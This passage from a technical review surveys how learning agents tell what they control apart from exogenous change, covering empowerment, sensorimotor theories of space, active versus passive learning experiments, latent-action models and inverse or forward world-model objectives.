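Exogenous factors contribute nothing to this total. In the game with four blocks, the information that the next frame carries about the key A splits into two parts:

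I(A; red′, yellow′, blue′, green′) = I(A; red′, yellow′) + I(A; blue′, green′ | red′, yellow′)

The last term is zero because blue and green move independently of the keys and of the other two blocks. It is zero however the player chooses the keys, so the maximum is the same whether or not the player can see blue and green.

Klyubin and colleagues put a box on the endless grid. Over five steps, an agent far from the box has an empowerment of 5.93 bits. A box that can't move blocks some paths, which slightly lowers the empowerment of a nearby agent, to a minimum of 5.86 bits, whether or not the agent can see the box. If the agent can push the box and see it, empowerment near the box rises to as much as 7.79 bits. If the agent can push the box but not see it, empowerment is 5.93 bits everywhere.

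An agent may have good reason to keep track of something it can't control if that thing changes the effects of its actions. Suppose the player has only "left" and "right", and a coin toss at each step decides whether the two keys are swapped. A player who sees only red learns nothing from its movement about which key was pressed, so empowerment is zero. If the screen also shows the coin, empowerment is one bit, although the player still can't influence the coin.

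This suggests that we can separate controllable features from the rest by leaving one feature out of the observations and checking whether empowerment falls. The method works for red and blue but fails when one feature is a perfect copy of another. If pink always moves with red, leaving out either one doesn't change empowerment, because the other carries the same information.

Calculating empowerment also requires the transition function. In their introduction *Empowerment*, Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013) point out that an agent's estimate of its own empowerment is only as good as its world model. They add that empowerment is not designed to make an agent explore. An agent can use it to identify the situations that give it control, but only after learning how its surroundings work by pressing keys.

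### Separating the body from the space around it

In all these examples the agent already sees separate blocks. A newborn animal, or a robot with its cables plugged in at random, has a harder problem. It receives one stream of numbers from its sensors and sends another to its motors, with no labels on either. *Is There Something Out There?* (Philipona, O'Regan and Nadal, 2003) proposes that a brain could arrive at the notions of body, environment and space by trying to explain how the two streams depend on each other with as few parameters as possible.

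Their method relies on an agent's ability to cancel some changes in its sensations by moving. If a lamp shifts to the left, an agent that shifts left by the same amount gets its old sensations back. If the lamp changes colour, no movement will undo the change. If the agent closes its eyes, nothing the lamp does will produce quite the same sensations. So some changes can be produced only by the body, some only by the environment, and some by either one and cancelled by the other. The last group reflects the space that the body and the environment share.

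To count the dimensions of this group, let b be the number of independent ways in which the sensations can change when only the body moves, e the number when only the environment moves, and j the number when both move. Adding b and e counts the shared changes twice, so

dimensions of shared space = b + e − j

A camera slides along a rail and can open or close its shutter. It faces a lamp that slides along a parallel rail. The camera can change the image in two ways (position and brightness), and the lamp can change it in one (position). Together they can change it in only two ways, because both affect position. Adding the separate counts and subtracting the combined count gives 2 + 1 − 2 = 1, which matches the single dimension of the space, a line.

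In *Perception of the structure of the physical world using unknown multimodal sensors and effectors*, Philipona, O'Regan and colleagues tried a more robust version of the method on a simulated rat's head surrounded by nine small lights. The rat had two eyes with 40 light-sensitive cells each, two ears and eight whiskers. A random mixture turned these 90 signals into 300 inputs, and another random mixture turned 300 motor outputs into the 16 quantities that controlled the head and eyes. The algorithm had access only to the 300 inputs and 300 outputs.

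The algorithm first varied its motor commands while the lights stayed still. The inputs changed in 14 independent ways, or dimensions, rather than 16, because in each eye the pupil and the eyelids both change the amount of light. Then the algorithm held its command constant while the lights moved, and it found 27 dimensions, three for each light. The two sets of changes together had 35 dimensions, so they shared 14 + 27 − 35 = 6. These are the six ways a rigid object can move in three-dimensional space, along three directions and around three axes.

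Of the rat's 14 dimensions, the eight that are not shared are rotations of the eyes and changes in the light they let in, which involve only the body. Of the 27 for the lights, the 21 that are not shared are changes in how the lights are arranged relative to one another. The algorithm also found motor commands for the six shared dimensions. These commands moved the head as a rigid whole, whereas random commands had also moved the eyes and lids. The algorithm could not yet distinguish changes in the head's position from rotations.

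The method finds any change the agent can cancel, whether or not that change is spatial. If all nine lights could dim together, the rat could compensate by opening both pupils, and the count would come to seven. In *Space as an invention of biological organisms*, O'Regan (2013) embraces this point and argues that spatial notions require only such "compensable" changes, not a real physical space.

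The agent also has to be able to move. *Learning agent's spatial configuration from sensorimotor invariants* (2018) derives space from the structure of the agent's interactions with the world rather than from the input to its outward-facing senses. An agent that can only slide back and forth will find at most one shared dimension, however many its surroundings have. But an agent doesn't need a wide output channel to move in all six dimensions. Twelve keys, one for each direction along each dimension, would be enough, even if the agent could press only one at a time.

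A more practical difficulty is that the lights stayed still while the rat learned about its body. On the grid, blue and green never stop moving, so the agent would have to average out their movements. The sensors must also be rich enough to register every change in the environment. Philipona and colleagues acknowledge that the method in the original letter needed unrealistic accuracy.

All of these procedures show that the information is available to an agent, sometimes after only a few key presses. But researchers designed the procedures, and a network that learns from rewards is not told to count matches, compare predictions or look for changes it can cancel. If the player's block is red in every game, training can build this into the network's weights, so the network never has to detect a contingency. If the colours change between games, a network that plays well must use the evidence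 somehow, but experiments are needed to find out whether it learns a general fact about what it controls or only a few tricks that raise its score.

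## Learners that act compared with learners that only watch

Whether an agent has to act to learn what it controls depends on what it would observe if it only watched. A person who watches both a player's keys and the screen could work out which block the keys control, just as the player does, but this would be much harder from the screen alone. Researchers tend to call learning from a recording of a game "passive" whether the recording contains single frames in no order, frames in order, or frames in order plus the key that the player pressed before each one.

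### Two kittens and two networks

Richard Held and Alan Hein published the best-known experiment on this question in 1963. They raised kittens in the dark and then placed them in pairs in a lit carousel. One kitten in each pair walked, and a mechanism carried the other along, so that it got equivalent visual stimulation but couldn't walk anywhere itself. Only the kittens that walked learned to guide their behaviour by sight.

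The carried kitten was worse off than the person looking over the player's shoulder. It saw much the same as its partner but had no access to its partner's motor commands. Its own leg movements had no effect on where it went, so it would have been right to learn that its legs didn't control what it saw. The experiment shows that seeing the same things isn't enough. It can't show whether a kitten has to choose its movements or only needs to know what they were, because no kitten had one without the other. Held and Hein tested behaviour, so their results don't establish what either kitten represented.

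Actions other than walking might also matter. Hein later proposed that kittens gain visual control in stages. First their eye movements come to guide their head movements, then walking in the light gives them a map of the space around the body, and finally seeing their own limbs move lets them reach for things. If this is right, each ability depends on seeing the results of a particular kind of movement.

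Ostrovski, Castro and Dabney (2021), in *The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, built a machine version of the experiment in which the passive learner gets much more information. Two networks of the same design learned an Atari game. Only one of them played, but both learned from the recorded frames, actions and rewards. When the researchers tested the passive network, it still played badly in most games. Across 57 games, the two networks preferred different actions in more than three quarters of situations on average.

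In another version, the passive network started as an exact copy of a trained player and kept learning from that player's games. Its play quickly got worse in all but the easiest games.

Ostrovski and colleagues trace this mainly to gaps in the data. Their networks estimate the total reward that should follow each action and choose the action with the highest estimate. A good player rarely takes bad actions, so its games contain little evidence of where those actions lead, and the passive network has to extrapolate. If it overestimates a bad action, it can't discover the mistake by trying it. Consistent with this explanation, the passive network did better when the active one took more random actions. It also did much better when 10 to 20% of its data came from its own play, and the gap between the two networks disappeared when half did.

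Pong, which has only three actions, was an exception. Having fewer actions may help a learner that only watches, since it leaves fewer untried actions to misjudge. But Pong isn't a good test of this because, as Ostrovski and colleagues point out, its actions often have no lasting consequences.

The passive network's failure to choose good actions doesn't necessarily mean that it represented the game poorly. When all but its last layer came from the active network, it played as well as the active network did. Passive training was enough for the last layer in that case, but the representation that layer used came from a network that had learned by acting.

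### What still pictures leave out

The formal case for acting starts from a definition of a good representation that Higgins and others proposed in 2018. They treat actions as transformations of the world and require the agent's representation to mirror them. Let w be a state of the world, f(w) the agent's representation of it, and g a transformation such as "move one cell to the right". The requirement is

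f(g · w) = g · f(w)

The agent must arrive at the same representation whether the world changes and the agent represents the result (left), or the agent represents the old state and applies its own internal version of the change (right).

Suppose red is alone on an 8 by 8 grid whose opposite edges join, so that moving right from column 8 leads to column 1. A representation made up of red's column and row meets the requirement if it comes with a rule for each key. The rule for "right" adds one to the column, except that 8 becomes 1. The representation is also "disentangled", because the horizontal keys change only the column and the vertical keys change only the row.

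Caselles-Dupré, Garcia-Ortiz and Filliat (2019), in *Symmetry-Based Disentangled Representation Learning requires Interaction with Environments*, prove that an agent can't learn such a representation from unordered still pictures. A complete set of pictures shows red in each of the 64 cells, and the set is the same whether "right" takes red from column 1 to column 2 or from column 1 to column 5. Their own example is an agent that changes colour. The pictures would be the same whether its colours cycle in the order red, green, blue or red, blue, green.

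The paper also gives a minimum number of alternative worlds, but this number is too high. For the three colours, the formula gives five, but three colours have only two cyclic orders, so there is only one alternative. The theorem still holds because one alternative is enough to make the learner fail.

However, the title claims more than the paper proves. By "interaction", Caselles-Dupré and colleagues mean training on transitions, each made up of a frame, an action and the next frame, which someone else could have recorded. The theorem rules out training on unconnected frames alone, but it doesn't compare a learner that acts with one that watches someone else act.

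It also leaves out the intermediate case, in which the learner sees the frames in order but not the keys pressed. A video would show that red only moves between neighbouring cells, which rules out most of the alternative worlds. But if the player presses "left" and "right" equally often and at random, a world with the two keys swapped would produce the same videos.

Caselles-Dupré and colleagues trained a network on 15,000 transitions from a small world with joined edges. The network represented the agent's position with four numbers, two for horizontal position and two for vertical, because moving around a loop is a rotation, and a linear rule needs two numbers to represent one. For each action, it learned a matrix, a table of weights that turns the old four numbers into the new ones. These matrices were very close to the ideal ones. But the researchers had designed the network so that horizontal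 and vertical actions worked on separate pairs of numbers. Without this constraint, it still learned what each action did but mixed the two directions together.

The definition also requires the transformations to form a mathematical group, in which every transformation has another that undoes it. On a walled grid, "right" moves red from column 7 to column 8, but leaves it in column 8 if it is already there. No single sequence of keys can undo "right" in both cases, so the keys don't form a group. Pushing yellow against a wall breaks the rule too.

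In *Algebras of actions in an agent's representations of the world*, Dean, Alonso and Mondragón (2023) extend the approach to actions like these. They count two sequences of actions as the same if both lead to the same final state from every starting state. On a 2 by 2 grid with joined edges, "up" and "down" are the same in this sense, and so are "left" and "right". The agent can perform infinitely many sequences of actions, but each is equivalent to one of four: do nothing, change row, change column, or change both. An agent that has learned how these four combine knows all the ways it can transform its world.

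Dean and colleagues also provide an algorithm that computes the full table of combinations, including for worlds with irreversible actions. The algorithm requires that the agent cause every change in the world. The grid with four blocks doesn't meet this condition because the agent doesn't cause all the changes in the blue and green blocks, which are the ones it would need to separate from itself.

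### Learning how to experiment from recordings

Recordings can reveal more than correlations, contrary to a common objection to learning from them, because they can show experiments. For example, a recording might show someone freezing the pink block to see whether the red one still moves. In *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*, Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023) asked whether an agent could learn from such recordings how to run its own experiments.

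The main task has five variables, A to E, which influence one another in a pattern that changes every episode. The agent sees all five values. At each step it chooses one of ten actions (about 3.3 bits), each of which sets one variable to 4 or −4. The agent gets five steps to explore, enough to set each variable once. It then receives a goal, such as making E as large as possible.

The agent trained only by imitation, learning to predict the actions of an expert program that first set each variable in turn and then took the best action for the goal. D never influenced E in the training episodes, even indirectly. In the test episodes, E depended mostly on D or on variables that acted through D. An agent that had only memorised which variables affect E would have ignored D.

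The agents earned close to the highest possible reward in these tests. Their choices were also closer to the best ones than those given by several simple rules, such as repeating whichever action had given the highest value of E or choosing the variable most correlated with E. This is good evidence that they used the results of their own experiments.

In a version with ten variables, a cue marked the five that mattered in each episode. The agents learned to experiment on only those five, even when that combination of five had never occurred in training.

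The agents needed varied recordings to do well. The original training data covered 1,277 patterns of influence. Agents trained on 428 patterns coped less well with the new link from D to E, and those trained on 195 did poorly. The agents also needed to be able to act. Lampinen and colleagues trained and tested other agents that only watched the variables change by themselves. Those agents performed much worse, though better than agents with no exploration phase.

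In a harder task, the agent saw objects as pixels and had to find out whether colour, shape or texture determined the reward. It could change an object's features and then pick up an object to see if it was rewarded. Imitation worked well only if the agent also learned to predict verbal explanations, such as that the object was correct because its shape was unique. In a related experiment, the rewarded object was unique in all three features, so the agent couldn't tell from the rewards which feature mattered. Agents that had learned to predict explanations about shape later chose by shape, and those that had learned to predict explanations about texture chose by texture. Language models learn from text full of such explanations, and Lampinen and colleagues found similar results with one.

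These agents succeeded where the passive Atari networks failed, probably because their task was easier. An imitator only has to predict what the expert would do, whereas the Atari networks also had to evaluate actions that a good player avoids. The expert also tried every variable in every episode, so its recordings had fewer gaps.

The result suggests that someone who has watched many games on the grid, keys included, could learn the strategy of pressing "right" a few times at the start of each game and noting which block responds. They would still have to use that strategy in the next game to find out which colour the keys control, because they couldn't learn this from any recording. Lampinen and colleagues didn't test this kind of discovery. Each variable had its own two actions in every episode, so the agents never had to work out which variable an action was connected to. They also stress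 that their causal structures were small and that active learning can still be much more effective.

### Inferring the actions from video

Most video comes without a record of anyone's actions, and latent-action models try to infer them. *Latent Action Learning Requires Supervision in the Presence of Distractors* (Nikulin, Zisman and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual design, which trains two networks together. An inverse model takes two successive frames and outputs a short code, the latent action. A forward model takes the first frame and the code, and predicts the second frame. Only the inverse model receives the second frame, so the code has to carry whatever is new in that frame.

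If the code could hold a whole frame, the inverse model could copy the second frame into it. Designers therefore make the code small, for example by allowing only a limited set of values, so that the inverse model has to summarise the change. When an agent's actions cause nearly all of the change, the best summary is the action itself. On a grid where only red moves, five values would be enough to represent the five keys, though the values wouldn't be labelled with the keys they stand for.

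To turn this into a working agent, researchers train a policy to predict the latent actions in the videos. Then they use a small number of recordings with known actions to train a decoder, which translates latent actions into real ones.

When other blocks also move, nothing in the video shows that the red one is the player's. Suppose the player presses the four direction keys at random and seven other blocks also move at random. A code with four values can describe the movement of one block, and describing any of the other seven reduces the prediction error as much as describing the red one. If one of the others were larger, describing it would reduce the error more.

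*What Do Latent Action Models Actually Learn?* (Zhang, Pearce and colleagues, 2025) analyses latent action learning in a linear model and connects it to principal component analysis, which summarises data by the directions in which they vary most. The model can therefore represent a change that nobody controls instead of the action, if that change varies more.

Lee, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Why Latent Actions Fail, and How to Prevent It*, prove that in such a model the best possible code always contains some information about exogenous changes, as long as these changes affect the observations in every direction. This is because the forward model has to reproduce the new background and can get information about it only from the code. They find that the amount of interference depends on how often the background changes and on how sensitive the network's representation of the scene is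 to those changes. Designers have little control over how often the background changes, but they can choose a vision network that attends to the parts of the image that matter for the task.

They also tested this on paired videos of different robot arms performing the same action. They gave the inverse model a first frame with one robot and a second frame with the other, then used the resulting code in the forward model to predict what followed the first frame. If the code contained only the action, the prediction should have shown the first robot after its movement, but it looked more like the second robot. Its match to the first robot was 7.3 decibels worse than that of an ordinary prediction for that robot, while its match to the second was only 1.9 decibels worse. The corresponding squared errors were about 5.4 and 1.5 times as large.

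This clearly shows that the code can contain information about a robot's appearance. It is weaker evidence that the code does so in ordinary video, where one robot never turns into another between frames.

### How far a few action labels go

Nikulin and colleagues measured how much visual distractions harm latent-action models, using four simulated bodies that ranged from a running cheetah to a walking humanoid. They recorded 5,000 episodes of each body, with videos playing in the background, a shaking camera and changing body colours. A standard latent-action model did badly under these conditions, and imitating only the few recordings with known actions worked better.

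A redesigned version of the model compared frames up to ten steps apart and predicted a compact description of the next frame instead of its pixels, among other changes. A linear probe recovered the real actions from the new codes about eight times more accurately than from the original codes.

But part of this improvement came from widening the code from 128 numbers to 8,192. A wider code helps a model that can't separate actions from background, because it can record nearly everything, including the action. Nikulin and colleagues acknowledge that the probe shows only that the codes contain the action. When agents learned to act from these codes, their performance at most doubled and was only slightly better than simple imitation.

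Nikulin and colleagues improved performance by using the known actions earlier. Researchers already need a few known actions to train the decoder. Nikulin and colleagues also used them while the model was still learning the latent actions, by requiring the codes to predict them. With actions for at most 128 of the 5,000 episodes, about 2.5%, the agents reached 44% of the score of an imitator that had all the actions. This was roughly four times the performance without the change. The code could also be much smaller. Shrinking it from 8,192 numbers to 64 reduced performance by 16%, compared with 63% without the labels.

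The grid with eight blocks suggests why a few labels can help so much. Three known key presses are usually enough to identify the player's block, and the rest of the video can then show how that block behaves. Real video is far messier, which may be why 2.5% of the labels recovered less than half of the performance.

Even so, the labels didn't make the network separate what the agent controls from everything else. Nikulin and colleagues trained a decoder to redraw the original frames from the network's internal description, and the decoder could still redraw the background videos. An inverse model trained only on real actions, over several time steps, left out both the background and the colour of the body. It separated what the agent controls more cleanly, but was worse at identifying actions in front of backgrounds it hadn't seen.

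Other researchers are trying to do without labels at this stage. *Segment to Focus* (2026) aims to restore the quality of latent actions amid distracting movement, though it still uses a small labelled set to train the decoder. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026), a survey, lists several other aids. Filming a scene from several angles can separate camera movement from changes in the scene, and pairs of recordings that differ only in an intervention can show which changes the agent caused. The survey also warns that accurate reconstruction is weak evidence that a model has found what the agent controls.

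### What each comparison isolates

The experiments all seem to compare acting with watching, but the difference between the learners varies a great deal.

| Comparison | What both learners have | What only one of them has |
|---|---|---|
| Kittens in the carousel | Equivalent views | Movements that change the view |
| Active and passive Atari networks | The same frames, actions and rewards | Data that come from its own choices |
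| Theorem on still pictures | Pictures of every state | The order of the pictures and the actions between them |
| Imitators with five variables | Recordings of an expert, and a view of all five values | Experiments, both in the recordings and in the test |
| Latent-action models with distractors | The same videos and the same few action labels | Use of the labels while the latent actions form |

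Recordings that include actions can teach a learner what those actions do, and even how to investigate a new situation. They are less reliable for judging actions that the recorded agent avoided. If the recordings leave out the actions, the learner needs some other way to tell which movements the agent caused, and in busy scenes the most conspicuous movement may have a different cause.

A recording that includes every action still shows what another agent controls. The learner can use this knowledge only if its own outputs correspond to that agent's. Lampinen and colleagues guaranteed this by giving the imitator the same ten actions as the expert. Nikulin and colleagues tried the harder case, training latent-action models on three of their four simulated bodies and then using the fourth. Adding labels from the fourth body during this training helped, but the resulting agents did no better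 than agents trained on those labels alone.

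## World models trained to separate the controllable from the rest

A designer can train an agent to separate what it controls from everything else by building that separation into the training objective, the quantity that training minimizes or maximizes. Researchers have tried several such objectives since 2017. Some train the agent to represent only what it can control, while others train it to model the rest as well, but separately.

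### One feature for each thing the agent can change

*Independently Controllable Factors* (2017) proposes that each feature in an agent's representation should be something the agent can change without changing the others. The method starts with an autoencoder, a network that compresses a picture into a few numbers and then rebuilds the picture from them. These numbers are the features f₁, f₂ and so on. Each feature fₖ has its own policy πₖ, which learns to change that feature and leave the others still. Selectivity measures how well an action a does this:

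sel(s, a, k) = E[ |fₖ(s′) − fₖ(s)| / Σⱼ |fⱼ(s′) − fⱼ(s)| ]

It is the share of the total change that falls on feature k, averaged over the possible next states s′. Training minimises

(reconstruction error) − λ Σₖ E[ Σₐ πₖ(a | s) sel(s, a, k) ]

where the reconstruction error measures how much the rebuilt picture differs from the original, and λ sets how much selectivity counts.

Suppose red is alone on the grid. Its column and row describe its position completely, but so do their sum and difference, and an autoencoder could rebuild the picture from either pair. Pressing "right" changes the column by one and doesn't change the row, so the column has a selectivity of 1. The same press changes both the sum and the difference by one, so each has a selectivity of only ½. The extra term therefore favours the column and the row.

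In the simplest experiment, four keys moved a small square around a 12 by 12 grid of pixels. The network learned features for the square's horizontal and vertical position, even when up to half of the key presses did nothing or had a random effect. A plain autoencoder also rebuilt the pictures accurately but did not learn these features. With two handwritten digits and eight keys, selectivity alone was enough to recover all four coordinates. In a small maze game with two identical "up" keys and a diagonal one, the network used the same feature for both "up" keys and no separate feature for the diagonal. *Independently Controllable Features*, an earlier paper by Bengio, Thomas and colleagues (2017), reports a similar result for two identical "down" keys.

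Nothing in these worlds moved unless the agent moved it. Selectivity gives the wrong answer if the grid also contains the drifting blue block, because it counts any change that follows an action, including change that would have happened anyway. When the player presses "stay", only blue moves, so blue's column accounts for all of the change and gets a selectivity of 1. A policy that always presses "stay" would therefore seem to control blue perfectly.

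*Independently Controllable Factors* acknowledges that the method can't account for other agents or for things that move by themselves. It also notes that if a scene may contain any number of objects, it is unclear which of them the third feature should describe.

### Inferring the action from its effects

An inverse model doesn't make this mistake, because it can ignore whatever doesn't help to reveal the key. The usual objective is to minimise

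E[ −log p(aₜ | f(xₜ), f(xₜ₊₁)) ]

where x is a frame and f is an encoder, a network that turns each frame into a code. In words, the codes of two successive frames should reveal the action between them as reliably as possible.

Pathak and others used this objective in 2017 to make an agent curious. Their agent also has a forward model, which predicts the next code from the current code and the action. The agent's reward grows with the prediction error. If the agent predicted whole frames instead, it could get rewards forever by watching green, whose moves are random. When the codes leave green out, the agent should be rewarded only for surprises about things that reveal its actions. *Learning to Play With Intrinsically-Motivated, Self-Aware Agents* (Haber, Mrowca and colleagues, 2018) credits the method with faster exploration in a video game.

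But a code can be perfect for inferring single actions and still fail to identify the agent's position. Suppose red moves around a loop of eight cells, and the player has the keys "left", "right" and "stay". An encoder labels the cells, in order, A, B, C, D, A, B, C, D. A change from A to B means "right", a change from A to D means "left", and no change means "stay". Four labels are enough to infer every key press, but each label stands for two cells on opposite sides of the loop. An agent that used this code to look for a reward in the first cell would often end up in the fifth.

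Lamb, Islam and colleagues (2022), in *Guaranteed Discovery of Control-Endogenous Latent States with Multi-Step Inverse Models*, solve this problem by looking further ahead. Their method, AC-State, minimises

E[ −log P(aₜ | f(xₜ), f(xₜ₊ₖ); k) ]

with k drawn at random between 1 and some maximum K. The model has to infer the first action on the way from one frame to another frame k steps later. Of all the encoders that do this as well as possible, AC-State chooses the one with the fewest distinct codes.

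Suppose red starts in the third cell of the loop and two steps later is in a cell labelled A. If this is the first cell, the player must have begun with "left", and if it is the fifth, with "right". Both cells have the same label, so the best encoder must give them different codes. Blue's position never helps to identify the player's first move, so the requirement to use the fewest codes excludes it from the encoding.

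Lamb and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data, this objective recovers exactly the controllable part of the state. They assume that this part has finitely many states, changes deterministically and lets the agent get from any state to any other. They also assume that each frame shows the full state and that the agent chooses its actions independently of exogenous factors. If a player always pressed "right" when blue was in column 4, blue's position would help predict which key was pressed, so the encoder would keep that position.

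Lamb and colleagues acknowledge that their assumptions exclude irreversible changes and make arms with many joints infeasible to model. These assumptions therefore also exclude the grid with the yellow block.

In a test of AC-State, a robot arm with four commands, or 2 bits per step, moved between nine positions. A television, flashing lights and drinking-bird toys provided distractions. AC-State learned a separate code for each position and left out the distractions. A one-step inverse model merged three of the positions, and an autoencoder merged positions that looked alike.

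In another test, the screen showed nine mazes, each with its own agent. After training with the actions of one agent, the encoder kept that agent's position and discarded the other eight mazes. This is strong evidence that actions alone are enough for an encoder to learn which part of a scene to follow. Neither test used rewards, and many of the experiments needed only a few thousand steps of interaction.

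The data must still cover the whole controllable state. When a third of the actions sent the maze agent back to the top left corner, random actions failed to explore the maze. An agent that used its learned codes to plan routes to rarely visited states reached every part of the maze.

### Two errors in the guarantee

Levine, Stone and Zhang (2024), in *Multistep Inverse Is Not All You Need*, found that the guarantee doesn't hold as stated. Lamb and colleagues had assumed that K need be no larger than D, the greatest number of steps between any two controllable states. Levine and colleagues give a four-state example in which D is 3 but the encoder needs to look four steps ahead. They prove that if any number of steps is enough, 2D² + D steps are. For red alone on a walled 8 by 8 grid, D is 14 and this bound is 406. That grid needs no more than seven steps, because any two cells have a midpoint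 within seven steps of both, but some worlds need a number that grows with D².

In other worlds, no number of steps is enough. One of their counterexamples works like a block on a figure-of-eight track. At the junction, the player's key decides whether the block enters the left or right loop. Each loop has two more cells, which the block passes through whatever the player presses, so it returns to the junction every third step.

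If the block is on the left loop one or two steps after the junction, the player must have pressed "left". It makes no difference which of the two cells the block is in, so the encoder with the fewest codes has only three: junction, left loop and right loop. An agent with this code can't predict when it will next have a choice, because "left loop" is sometimes followed by "left loop" and sometimes by "junction".

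Levine and colleagues add a forward model that predicts the next code from the present code and the action. It contributes a second term to the objective:

E[ −log g(f(xₜ₊₁) | f(xₜ), aₜ) ]

With three codes, the forward model's prediction has a full bit of uncertainty whenever the block is on a loop. With five codes, one for each cell, the prediction has no uncertainty, so five codes give a lower combined loss. The forward term would be useless alone, because an encoder that gave every frame the same code would make the prediction perfect, but the inverse term rules out that encoder. Levine and colleagues prove that any encoder that minimises both terms together correctly represents the controllable part of the state, provided K is large enough.

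The two papers show that an inverse objective is hard to judge by intuition. *Uniqueness and Complexity of Inverse MDP Models* (2022) addresses the more general question of how far an inverse model and the policy together determine how an environment works. The answer is complicated, but sometimes they do determine it.

### When uncontrollable things matter

Even a perfect code for the controllable state may leave out information that a task requires. Suppose a piece of fruit falls on the left or the right with equal probability, and the player has one key press to move a paddle under it. The paddle's movement shows which key was pressed, so an inverse model can identify the key without encoding the fruit's position. A policy that uses a code without that position can catch at most half the fruit on average, whereas a policy that has the position can catch all of it.

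Rakelly, Gupta and colleagues analyse this problem in *Which Mutual-Information Representation Learning Objectives are Sufficient for Control?* (2021). They write the inverse objective as I(Aₜ; Zₜ₊ₖ | Zₜ), the mutual information between the action Aₜ and the later code Zₜ₊ₖ, given the present code Zₜ. In a small counterexample, a code that maximises this quantity merges two states that require different actions, and the agent earns half the best possible return. Requiring the code to predict the immediate reward as well doesn't help, because the two states can have the same immediate reward.

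They also tested a video game in which a paddle catches falling fruit. They trained encoders on 50,000 steps of random play, froze them, and then trained policies that saw only the encoders' codes. Policies that used encoders trained with the inverse objective learned more slowly and ended with lower scores. A decoder trained on those encoders' codes also located the fruit poorly.

Adding ten coloured circles to the background widened the gap between this objective and the ones that keep the fruit. An inverse model doesn't need to encode the circles, since they contain no information about the key. But Rakelly and colleagues' objective doesn't penalise irrelevant information, so the code may contain circles instead of fruit. AC-State does penalise it, but its objective equally allows the code to discard the fruit.

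A model that predicts the future without using the action has the opposite problem. In another version of the game, the paddle is a gripper that must be open to catch the fruit. One action opens or closes the gripper, so its present state doesn't help predict its future state. An encoder that maximised I(Zₜ₊ₖ; Zₜ), which leaves out the action, didn't retain the gripper's state, so a decoder could guess whether the gripper was open only about as well as chance.

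Rakelly and colleagues prove that the forward objective I(Zₜ₊₁; Zₜ, Aₜ) keeps enough information for any reward. It worked well in both versions of the game. But it must also represent every irrelevant thing that is predictable, such as blue's steady drift in a game where only red's position counts.

Driving shows why an agent shouldn't discard something merely because it can't control it. Lamb and colleagues give the example of cars on the far side of a divided freeway, which are safe to leave out because they can never interact with the agent's car. A traffic light is also outside the driver's control, and its colour doesn't alter what the pedals do. Rakelly and colleagues warn that an inverse code may therefore omit the light and that the resulting policy may run a red. AC-State's guarantee of optimal behaviour excludes such cases, because it holds only if the reward doesn't depend on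 exogenous factors.

Cars ahead in the same lane are a harder case because the driver doesn't control them, but they limit where the driver's own car can go. Lamb and colleagues include such obstacles in the state that the encoder should keep. However, their proof requires this state to change without randomness, and other drivers are not that predictable.

### Keeping both parts in separate branches

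A designer can avoid this loss by keeping the exogenous factors but modelling them in a separate branch. Iso-Dreamer and Denoised MDPs, both from 2022, are world models with separate branches for changes that depend on the action and changes that don't. In its simplest form, such a model has a code with two parts, s and e, and predicts them by

p(s′, e′ | s, e, a) = p(s′ | s, a) × p(e′ | e)

A decoder then draws the predicted frame from both parts, and training reduces the difference between the predicted frame and the real one.

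With separate branches, the lookup table for the grid with four blocks shrinks from about 83 million rows to 20,160 for red and yellow (one for each combination of their positions and a key) and 64 each for blue and green. A policy can still use the predictions for blue if blue turns out to matter, just as a driver's policy could use predictions about traffic.

But the formula alone doesn't guarantee the separation. It keeps the action out of e, but s can still contain blue, because the branch for s can predict blue and ignore the key. The designer has to add another constraint, such as a limit on the size of s.

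Lamb and colleagues accept that models such as Denoised MDPs can find the right controllable state, but object that the models must also learn to generate everything else. Their example is the video game *Link's Awakening*. The 2019 remake plays much like the 1993 original, but the file grew from 8 megabytes to 5.8 gigabytes, mostly because of better graphics. A model that had to reproduce the game's images would use most of its capacity on the graphics.

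Nunes, Dehban and colleagues (2024), in *Ego-Foresight*, use a split code to predict the visible movement of the agent's own body. An encoder turns a few recent frames into a list of numbers and divides it into a large scene part, hₛ, and a small agent part, hₐ. A recurrent network, which works step by step, takes the agent part and the planned actions and predicts what the agent part will be at a later step. A decoder then draws the later frame from the old scene part and the predicted agent part. The objective is to minimise

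E[ ‖x̂ − x‖² ]

where x̂ is the drawn frame and x the real one. Because the scene part is out of date, the small agent part must provide whatever has changed.

Training can start with a period of "motor babbling", in which the robot moves at random. Without this period, the robot soon makes only the movements that earn rewards, and the network gets too few examples of other movements to learn how actions affect the picture.

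After training, the agent part mainly affected the pixels that showed the robot. When the robot picked up a hammer, the network also predicted the hammer's movement, because the hammer now moved with the arm. But when the robot opened a door, the network predicted that the door would barely move. Nunes and colleagues explain that the door's movement did not follow the robot's consistently across episodes.

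This network models the body in a loose sense. It represents whatever moves predictably with the actions, including a held tool, but not joints or lengths. On the grid, it would treat a pink block that copied red perfectly as part of the agent.

Nunes and colleagues added this objective to two existing learning methods and tested them on simulated tasks, from using tools to walking. They report that it improved DrQ-v2, which learns from camera images without a world model, on 21 of 26 tasks and made it worse on none. It also improved TD-MPC2, which plans with a learned world model, on 8 of 10 tasks, with similar performance on the other two. The modified DrQ-v2 also did better overall than SEAR, which receives a mask showing which pixels belong to the robot. The advantage over the baselines was larger in tasks that involved tools.

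These gains are convincing, but the evidence that the separation caused them is weaker. None of the baselines adds the same prediction task without the split, so some of the benefit may come simply from predicting frames. Nunes and colleagues found that a larger agent part made learning worse, as expected if the separation mattered, but they tested this on only one door-opening task.

The design also relies on the agent's body being the most predictable thing that moves. On the grid, blue is as predictable as red, so the small agent part could include blue's position, and the recurrent network could predict blue's drift without using the actions.

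### A model of the world model's errors

Haber and colleagues built an agent with two networks, which they call a world model and a self-model. The agent was a sphere with a camera, placed in a simulated room with one or two objects such as cones and cylinders. It could move forwards or backwards, turn, and apply forces to any object it could see within two metres.

In the main version, the "world model" was an inverse model that inferred the agent's action from the images before and after it. The self-model received the last two images and a proposed action a, and predicted how large the world model's error would be at each of the next T steps. The agent added up the expected errors,

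σ(a) = Σᵢ Σ꜀ c · pᵢ(c | o, a)

where o stands for the images and pᵢ(c | o, a) is the predicted probability of an error of size c after i steps. It then chose actions with probability proportional to exp(βσ(a)), so that it preferred actions it expected its world model to get wrong. The constant β determined how strong this preference was.

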